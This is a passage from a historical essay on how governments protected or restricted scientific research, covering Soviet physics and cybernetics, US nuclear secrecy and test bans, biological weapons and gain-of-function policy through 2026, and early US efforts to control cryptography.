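Better evidence that the bomb protected physics comes from 1952. In June of that year the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov published an attack on relativity in a navy newspaper. Prominent physicists working on nuclear research protested to Beria in a secret letter, which historians have since found in the archives. A leading philosophy journal printed a reply by the theorist Vladimir Fock on "ignorant criticism" of physics, and Maksimov published little of note afterwards. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists* (Vizgin,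 1999) argues that physicists saved their field from the fate of biology by using the bomb in this way in the 1940s and 1950s. The Soviet bomb had been tested by 1952 but not by March 1949, and the claim that it protected physics at the earlier date depends on Golovin's account.

### Computers without cybernetics

In January 1950 the Soviet government issued a secret decree ordering two large high-speed digital computers, and at Stalin's request the decree named the people personally responsible for each. The designers of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defences needed computations that people using desk calculators could not finish in time.

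In the same years, Soviet newspapers and journals campaigned against cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener compared the brain to a digital computer and explained how bodies and societies regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat uses a room's temperature to control its heating. Soviet critics called these ideas idealistic, reactionary and imperialist. Gerovitch found that the same critics praised the computer itself as a real achievement and had no objection to using machines for calculation.

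Soviet computer designers gave up cybernetics to protect their machines. They wrote "storage" for "memory", "data" for "information" and "tracking device" for "servomechanism". A colleague advised Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the first Soviet stored-program computer, to avoid the term "logical operations" because logic belonged to philosophers. The American engineer Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* appeared in Russian as a theory of "electrical signal transmission", with a preface denouncing cybernetics. One scientist said openly that the new words would have the same meaning but would not allow Wiener's analogies.

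The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov turned the practice into a doctrine. He held that a scientific theory has an objective content, which is the same in every society, and a philosophical interpretation, which Soviet authors were free to condemn. Catholic censors had done much the same with Copernicus, keeping his calculations and correcting his claims about the world. Physicists also made this separation. *От редакции* (1952), an October editorial in Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk, a leading physics journal, kept Einstein's law of mass and energy for calculating the binding energies of nuclei, referred to a "theory of fast motions", and condemned foreigners who read idealism into the law.

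Changing a word does no harm if everyone in the room knows what it stands for. But Soviet computer designers had also promised, in effect, that a computer was only a calculator, which ruled out using it as a model in biology and the social sciences. Soviet attempts to apply computers to economic planning began only in the late 1950s, although a planned economy had obvious uses for them. Wiener's *Cybernetics* was not published in Russian until ten years after the original.

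Secrecy also damaged Soviet computing. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university computing department, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Although he had used only published sources, the censors blocked it for two years, and the party then ruled that it could appear only as a classified book. The Academy and a government ministry were building rival machines, and the ministry used secrecy to withhold information from the Academy. An engineer at the Academy's institute complained in 1955 that its staff knew more about research abroad than about the ministry's work. In December 1954 the institute's deputy director sent the party a classified report arguing that it was absurd to classify the mere existence of Soviet computers.

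The military also took nearly all the machine time. In 1955 a commission recommended that at least a fifth of the time at the Academy's new computing centre go to unclassified science, but the defence scientists on the commission mostly ignored the advice. Georgii Grechko, a cosmonaut who had worked at the centre, remembered nuclear designers using one of its machines by day and rocket designers using it by night, with perhaps five minutes left for theoretical astronomy. Military need had kept Soviet computing alive but had also narrowed it to the work the military wanted.

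### How far need protected a science

Stalin and Beria did not understand quantum mechanics, but they knew from their spies that the Americans had used it to build a bomb. Witnesses could see whether a nuclear test worked and whether a missile landed near its target. Geneticists had no comparable demonstration to set against Lysenko's promises. This suggests that rulers' need for a science protects it only when they can see that something they want depends on it.

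Military need improved a science's chances, but a field could survive without it. In 1951 Soviet chemists held a conference like the one the physicists had escaped. Its target was the theory of resonance, which uses quantum mechanics to describe a molecule as a blend of several structures, none of which exists by itself. The theory's supporters lost part-time posts and, for a while, access to the leading journals, but Pechenkin finds little lasting harm to research. Linguists had no weapon to offer, yet in 1950 Stalin himself intervened to drop a home-grown revolutionary doctrine in favour of conventional scholarship. Kojevnikov infers that skill and luck in party politics decided much of what happened in every field, and the geneticists' near-victory in the spring of 1948 supports him.

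The state protected useful people and results. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov that several thousand scientists could live very well, with country houses and cars. *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture* (Kojevnikov, 1999) contrasts this with his treatment of Piotr Kapitza, who had asked a few months earlier for scientists to have a share of authority. Stalin let Kapitza resign from the committee that ran the bomb project. According to The Independent, Yuli Khariton, a pioneer of the Soviet bomb, could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile someone he needed, but few others could do this. Even valuable physicists did not gain the right to speak freely. Landau's group did calculations for the bomb, yet a secret police report of December 1957, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), recorded his complaint that officials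 called him a cosmopolitan when he was an internationalist.

Nazi Germany is a useful comparison because its leaders protected a physicist before anyone expected an atomic bomb. In July 1937 the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* called Heisenberg a "white Jew" for defending Einstein's physics. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, through his mother, who knew Himmler's mother. Ludwig Prandtl, an aerodynamics expert whose work the air force valued, also defended him. After a long investigation, Himmler wrote in July 1938 that he had stopped the attacks, and told a subordinate that Germany could not do without a man who could train a new generation. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission five months later, so Himmler could not have been protecting Heisenberg for the sake of a bomb. A ruler may therefore protect a science because he expects it to be useful in general,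 if someone he trusts vouches for it. However, Himmler protected Heisenberg on the condition that he keep scientific results separate in future from the personal and political views of the scientists who had found them. In practice he could teach relativity but should not praise Einstein. He still lost the Munich professorship he had expected, which went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern theoretical physics.

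## Nuclear weapons research and test bans, 1945 to 1996

After August 1945 American leaders knew that physics mattered. They wanted more nuclear research and wanted to keep its results from everyone else. Over the next fifty years they also limited the research, giving up open-air tests of nuclear weapons in 1963 and all tests in the 1990s. Each time, the armed forces and the weapons laboratories asked for something in return.

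### One commission for everything

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the whole field under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret unless the Commission released it. A bomb design that a physicist worked out at home, with his own money, would have been secret as soon as he wrote it down. Lawyers later called such knowledge "born secret". Someone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress was continuing the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme.

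Congress wanted research to continue, so it ordered the Commission to fund private work on nuclear processes and exempted research from most of the licensing rules. The Commission owned all fissionable material and could give some to scientists, though never enough for a bomb. The restrictions were mainly on publication and access, and they hurt American industry too. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) describes how private firms told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress on nuclear power only if they could see more of the data. Officials also feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". This fear helped persuade Congress in 1954 to open much of the technical information to companies and encourage them to build reactors.

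From 1954 the Commission had to develop weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from private reactors. It often put promotion ahead of protection. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's own safety advisers warned that they did not know enough to call it safe at that site. The Commission granted the construction permit anyway. Ten years later part of the reactor's core melted, though nobody was hurt.

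The Commission damaged its reputation further over emergency cooling, the system that should flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. It had taken money from this kind of safety research to pay for work on breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tried the system on a model with a core nine inches long, and steam pressure drove about 90% of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. The results were not conclusive, because the model differed from a real power station in many ways. But the Commission tried to hide the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work.

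By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both, to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon wanted a separate agency that would license power stations faster. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety in January 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) traces how the Atomic Energy Commission's other work went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy. That work included the weapons laboratories, so the new regulator had no say over weapons research.

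### The hydrogen bomb decision

The first serious proposal to limit nuclear weapons research came from the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission reviewed its whole programme and asked whether to begin an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In this weapon, an atomic bomb heats deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release far more energy. The physicist Edward Teller had argued since 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, the United States could only delay it by some years.

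The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none endorsed a crash programme. Designers could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium, so no one could confine its use to military targets. Six members wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever build it.

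They also doubted that a hydrogen bomb would help much in a war. A blast spreads its energy through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area grows with the square of the radius. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb therefore destroys about 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area. A hundred atomic bombs could destroy the same area with a tenth of the total energy. The six members argued that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, America could reply comparably with its large stock of atomic bombs. The committee also asked for studies of new plants to make fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so the members were not proposing to disarm.

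The committee could see no experiment, other than an actual test, that would settle whether a design worked, so the government could not find out whether the bomb would work before deciding whether to develop it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. They thought the need for a test made such a pledge more practical, because American instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

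Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, reported to President Truman that the five commissioners had split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, with David Lilienthal, the chairman, in the majority. Gordon Dean, who favored developing it, objected that announcing restraint would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, who voted against the bomb, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon in about the same time as the United States.

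Truman accepted Dean's conclusion. In a letter of 31 January 1950, he ordered the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department (Truman, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). He also reserved any further official publicity about it to himself. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he publicly promised to continue work on all atomic weapons until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one in August 1953.

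Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. He reasoned that if the United States had waited and the Soviet Union had tested first, American atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while the laboratories caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the work. The two views are compatible. The Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb anyway, but the United States could have come second for a while without losing its ability to deter an attack.

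### Testing stopped for three years and then resumed

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against open-air testing spread, and governments also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to acquire the bomb. In January 1958, before deciding on a ban, President Eisenhower approved studies of what the United States would lose by suspending all tests, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

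The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva. None of them had signed a binding agreement to keep the pause going, and their laboratories had rushed to carry out tests before it began. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in any earlier year, and none in 1959 or 1960.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, and two months later exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a new series of open-air tests until April 1962. American commanders concluded that a rival could prepare in secret during a pause and gain half a year. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests, its most in any year.

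### How seismology decided what a treaty could ban

An open-air nuclear explosion throws radioactive debris into the wind, and aircraft from other states can collect it far outside the country responsible without anyone's permission. The United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test this way.

Underground tests trap most of the debris in the rock, so a monitoring state has to rely on seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at each seismic station is normally a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Seismologists can tell the two apart if the signal is strong. A weak signal is lost in background noise at most stations, so a small bomb looks much like a small earthquake.

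A common rule for explosions in hard rock is that magnitude is about 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*), where *Y* is the energy released in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. A five-kiloton test would therefore measure about magnitude 5.0. Roughly 1,500 earthquakes a year are at least that large. But a country could set off the same bomb in a large underground cavity, where the air absorbs much of the shock. The physicist Albert Latter proposed this in 1959, and an American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 cut the signal about seventyfold. With that reduction, the five-kiloton test would measure about magnitude 3.6, the same as a 0.07-kiloton test in hard rock. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so monitors would have about 25 times as many events to sort through.

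Inspectors could visit the doubtful sites and look for a drill hole or radioactive gas. By early 1963, the United States wanted at least seven such visits a year to Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected the Americans of wanting to spy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that they would not accept a total ban without adequate verification on the ground, but would not require it for a treaty that allowed underground tests.

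The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Verification determined which tests they could most easily agree to ban, but it was not the only consideration, because the American and Soviet governments also wanted to continue testing.

### What the generals asked for in 1963

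The Joint Chiefs of Staff had feared that a ban would keep the United States behind the Soviet Union in some areas. In their secret *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that August, they judged that the Soviet Union led in very powerful weapons and that the United States could not catch up without open-air tests. But Soviet scientists could probably catch up with the United States in small weapons by testing underground. Both sides would also remain ignorant of some effects of nuclear explosions, including those on missile defences.

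They still supported the treaty, because they thought the United States was clearly ahead in overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They also hoped the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their worst fear was that the West would relax, so they asked the government to run a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay ready to resume open-air testing at short notice, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. Under these conditions, which became known as the safeguards, they in effect accepted a limit on one method of research in exchange for a guarantee that research would continue.

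By 24 October the Atomic Energy Commission was already writing to a U.S. Congress committee about extra funds for the weapons programme in the current year. Testing also sped up. The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists more than 1,000 American tests up to September 1992. Excluding those held jointly with Britain, 347 took place by the end of 1963 and 683 afterwards. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970.

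The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a public health success because it ended open-air testing by the superpowers, but concludes that it also helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The safeguards gave the armed forces a continuing claim on the budget. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs were still reporting on whether the government was meeting them, and rated support for underground testing and the laboratories only marginally adequate.

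In 1974 the two superpowers tightened the limit slightly by agreeing to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. By the rule above, a 150-kiloton test registers at about magnitude 6.1, well above the level at which seismologists struggle. The two governments still argued for years about how accurately they could convert magnitude into kilotons.

### Simulation replaces testing

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress passed a temporary halt to testing in 1992 as part of a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill, partly because it also funded a large particle accelerator in Texas. The United States stopped testing that September. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification and about whether the weapons would stay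 reliable. The treaty has never entered into force, but the American halt continued.

As in 1963, the weapons establishment obtained safeguards. President Clinton promised to maintain the laboratories and the ability to test again, and said he would consider leaving the treaty if his officials could no longer vouch for a type of warhead essential to deterrence. The main safeguard was stockpile stewardship, a new programme on which the Department of Energy planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year.

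Stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear tests with indirect evidence about whether warheads still work. Each year technicians take apart a few warheads of every type and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of aging. Scientists then measure how the aged materials behave. They squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives, using too little of it or compressing it too weakly to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and take X-ray images of mock-up warheads as they implode. They feed these measurements into computer programs that calculate the explosion from the first detonation to the final burst of energy, and they check the programs against the results of old tests. If a program matches past explosions and the measured effect of age is small, the laboratory directors can tell the president that the warhead should still work.

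Computer simulation of warheads works best for designs close to ones that someone has already tested. If a physicist changes a warhead substantially, the program has to simulate conditions that no test has covered. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it gave up much less by accepting the ban than a country with few tests did. China had carried out about 45 when it signed in 1996.

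The weapons laboratories found it harder to keep scientists than to preserve data. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an earlier expert review found that the laboratories struggled to keep and replace their best people, who could have good careers in private industry and were unsure that the weapons programme had a future. The Council judged that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if the government kept paying for the work and the staff.

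### Did the limits slow anything?

The test ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 support the view that governments limit weapons research only when they have a substitute. Underground tests replaced open-air ones, and simulation later replaced underground tests. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, with no substitute and no agreed way of checking, the pause lasted less than three years. In 1949 the US government's scientific advisers had offered atomic bombs as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman was not convinced that they would be enough. On this view, a test ban mostly changes the method of research, and the state depends on nuclear weapons as much as before.

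But the states that accepted the bans did lose some knowledge. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed what they would give up, and the United States has not fielded a warhead of wholly new design since testing ended. The end of the Cold War explains part of that, since the armed forces had less need for new warheads just as they lost the ability to test them. Nobody can cleanly separate the two causes, because the United States has never urgently needed a new type of warhead while forbidden to test.

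How much a test ban hinders a new nuclear state depends on the weapon it wants. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the CIA thought a country could build a crude atomic bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima without testing it, but would need tests for a thermonuclear weapon. South Africa confirmed the first point when it secretly built six simple bombs without a full nuclear test. India signed the 1963 treaty and in 1974 exploded its first device underground, as the treaty allowed. A complete ban that everyone obeyed would therefore do little to prevent a first bomb, but it would make it much harder for a new nuclear state to develop the thermonuclear weapons that the established powers already have.

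## Limits on biological and cryptographic research, 1969 to 2025

Nuclear test bans let the United States keep its weapons and study them by other means. In November 1969 President Nixon went further with biological weapons, which spread disease through bacteria, viruses or the poisons they make. He gave up the weapons and limited military research on them to defence. Within ten years the US government was also trying to restrict private research on ciphers, but by 2000 it had dropped or loosened nearly all of these rules.

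### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The US biological warfare programme had "reached fruition" after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the subject. Its stocks included over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers.

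Opponents of the Vietnam War had begun to criticise chemical and biological weapons. In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended a review because he expected the criticism to grow. It took officials more than six months and was the first such review in over fifteen years.

The military case for biological weapons was weak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Nixon's security adviser Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. An infection takes days to disable a soldier, and wind and sunlight affect where a cloud of germs goes and how much of it survives, so a commander could not rely on the weapons in battle. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to accept a scientific panel's advice to renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy the stocks.

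The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from another way to kill a city's people. But for a poor country, germ weapons might be a cheap substitute for an atomic bomb, and Meselson argued that American research was showing such countries how to make them. By that reasoning, the United States would be safer if nobody developed biological weapons further, even though it was ahead.

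Officials found it hard to say which research should stop. On 10 November they offered the National Security Council a choice between keeping weapons ready for use, keeping only research into attack and defence, and keeping only research into defence. Minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019) record that a review group sent the options paper back and asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The two differ little in a laboratory, because testing whether a vaccine protects people against airborne anthrax requires making airborne anthrax.

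Nixon's public *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) confined research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures". Kissinger's secret order of the same day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (U.S. State Department, 1969), still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where planners needed it to work out a defence. The limit therefore depended more on an experiment's purpose than on what the experiment involved.

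Nixon argued that the country would lose little by the decision. He said that the intelligence services would go on watching other countries' programmes, so an enemy who cheated could not take the United States by surprise. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, also said that defensive research might "break new ground with regard to immunization". In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army then held 23,000 cartridges of a lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin that made people sick without killing them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only the non-lethal toxin was worth further research.

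The government did not fully obey the president. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. Small stocks matter more with germs than with plutonium, because germs multiply and a single vial can be grown back into an arsenal. A bacterium that divides every half hour has more than a billion descendants after fifteen hours if it has enough food (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion).

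### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also agreed to give up the equipment for delivering them. The convention does not explicitly ban research, and it does not specify how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory may hold.

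The treaty also did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had vetoes. Seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear test, but not a tank growing anthrax, which looks much like one growing vaccine. The American government could accept such a treaty because it had already given up biological weapons and would have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

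The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation Meselson found plausible in the 1980s. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible for the outbreak, Meselson led a team that went to Sverdlovsk and plotted where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

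Soviet leaders may have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Wampler points to the CIA's stock and to the permission for research into offensive uses, and notes that the retired head of the American programme had boasted in 1964 of what a cloud of bacteria could do to the Soviet Union. Suspicion does not fully explain the Soviet expansion, which began before anyone outside knew of the CIA's stock. But under a treaty that permits defensive research and has no inspectors, a country that complies cannot prove it.

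Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush refused to sign it. Officials doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and feared that inspections would endanger companies' trade secrets and American research that they considered defensive.

A few months later someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. According to an early analysis that Wampler quotes from The New York Times, the powder closely resembled what the American military had made before 1969. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish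 where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the most lethal biological attack in American history came out of the research that Nixon had allowed to continue.

### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

Civilian biologists do experiments that resemble weapons research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American funding, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team put a few mutations into the virus and then passed it from one ferret to the next until it could spread through the air between cages. Researchers call work that gives a virus or bacterium a new or stronger ability "gain-of-function" research.

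Governments want gain-of-function research because it might warn them of a pandemic. If scientists know which mutations let a bird virus spread among mammals, they can look for them in samples from farms. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, also lists designing vaccines and other countermeasures among the research's aims. Critics reply that the same mutation can behave differently in another strain, so the warning may be of little use.

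The virus could escape and start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for one year with a new, highly transmissible flu strain had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one. At that rate, ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance. Fouchier answered that his laboratory's precautions made the true risk negligible. Nobody can settle the argument from experience, because the estimates depend on accident rates from laboratories with different equipment and rules.

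Officials first tried to limit publication. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details of the ferret experiments. It later withdrew its objection to one paper and most of its objections to the other, and both appeared in 2012. Officials limited the research itself in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox that summer. The government stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

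The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. Some of the work was hard to separate from vaccine development. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may have to adapt the virus to infect them, which gives it a new host. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a committee in the health department became responsible for weighing the risks and benefits of each dangerous proposal. It reviewed only three in its first few years.

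On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter review policy was due to start, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, which they were given 120 days to do. The order covered work that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven results, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to useful drugs. It also asked for a plan, and if necessary a draft law, to control research done without federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, and that federal rules mostly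 do not reach private research, except work on a list of especially dangerous germs.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reports that the agency stopped accepting new applications for such work within two days. It then searched its existing grants and suspended more than 40, and an NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, found that at least 22 of the suspended grants concerned tuberculosis, a disease that kills more than a million people a year but is an unlikely source of a new pandemic. The wording of the order may explain why these grants were suspended, since scientists who study why tuberculosis drugs fail often work with resistant bacteria. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) complained on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were slowing work on treatments and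 diagnostic tests.

People who wanted the research to end were also unhappy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research.

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world, including the creation of "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. If experts think a project might produce a dangerous result, a new independent body has to review it, normally within 90 days. Agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is critical to national security or needed in a declared health or farming emergency. Scientists who break the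 rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy leaves two large areas open. Laboratories that take no federal money face no ban, but the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar reviews and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for funds. Scientists may also design new germs on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution on a list of concern. Otherwise, the policy applies only when someone proposes to make the organism. White House officials are to monitor how biology and AI develop together.

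According to CIDRAP, officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026. ASM objected that its broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead. Neither side has much evidence about what the research contributes. Pauses have stopped useful studies of tuberculosis and MERS, but it is much harder to name a vaccine or an early warning that came from the most dangerous flu experiments.

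### The government tries to keep ciphers secret

The American government was in a different position with cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA) reads other countries' communications, so it needed their ciphers to be weak. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and they rigged some of the machines so that they could read the messages. But American banks and companies needed strong ciphers to protect their payments and plans.

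Until the 1970s the NSA and its allies did most of the advanced research in cryptography. The ciphers of the time required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a proposal to give each person two keys, a public one that anyone could use to send them a message and a secret one for reading it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

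RSA encryption can be explained in a few lines, which makes it very hard to contain once someone has printed it. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver, who knows the secret number 7, raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can easily find the 7, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which the computers of the day could not split.

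In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers to warn that its members might break the arms export law by discussing cryptography where foreigners could hear. Stanford's lawyers worried about two of Hellman's students who were due to speak at a conference that October, so Hellman gave their talks while the students stood beside him. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to censor private researchers' ideas would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

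The government could also limit research through the patent system. A 1951 law let the patent office forbid inventors to disclose an invention if a defence agency thought disclosure would harm national security. In April 1978 the office issued these secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. They faced up to two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. Davida's university protested, newspapers covered both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle group's in October. Secrecy orders suit inventors who work for the army and expect to keep quiet, but these inventors wanted to publish or sell their work.

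The government had no more success limiting research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, told Adleman that it would not fund part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman did not want to depend on an agency that might classify his results, and the Foundation backed down after the dispute became public.

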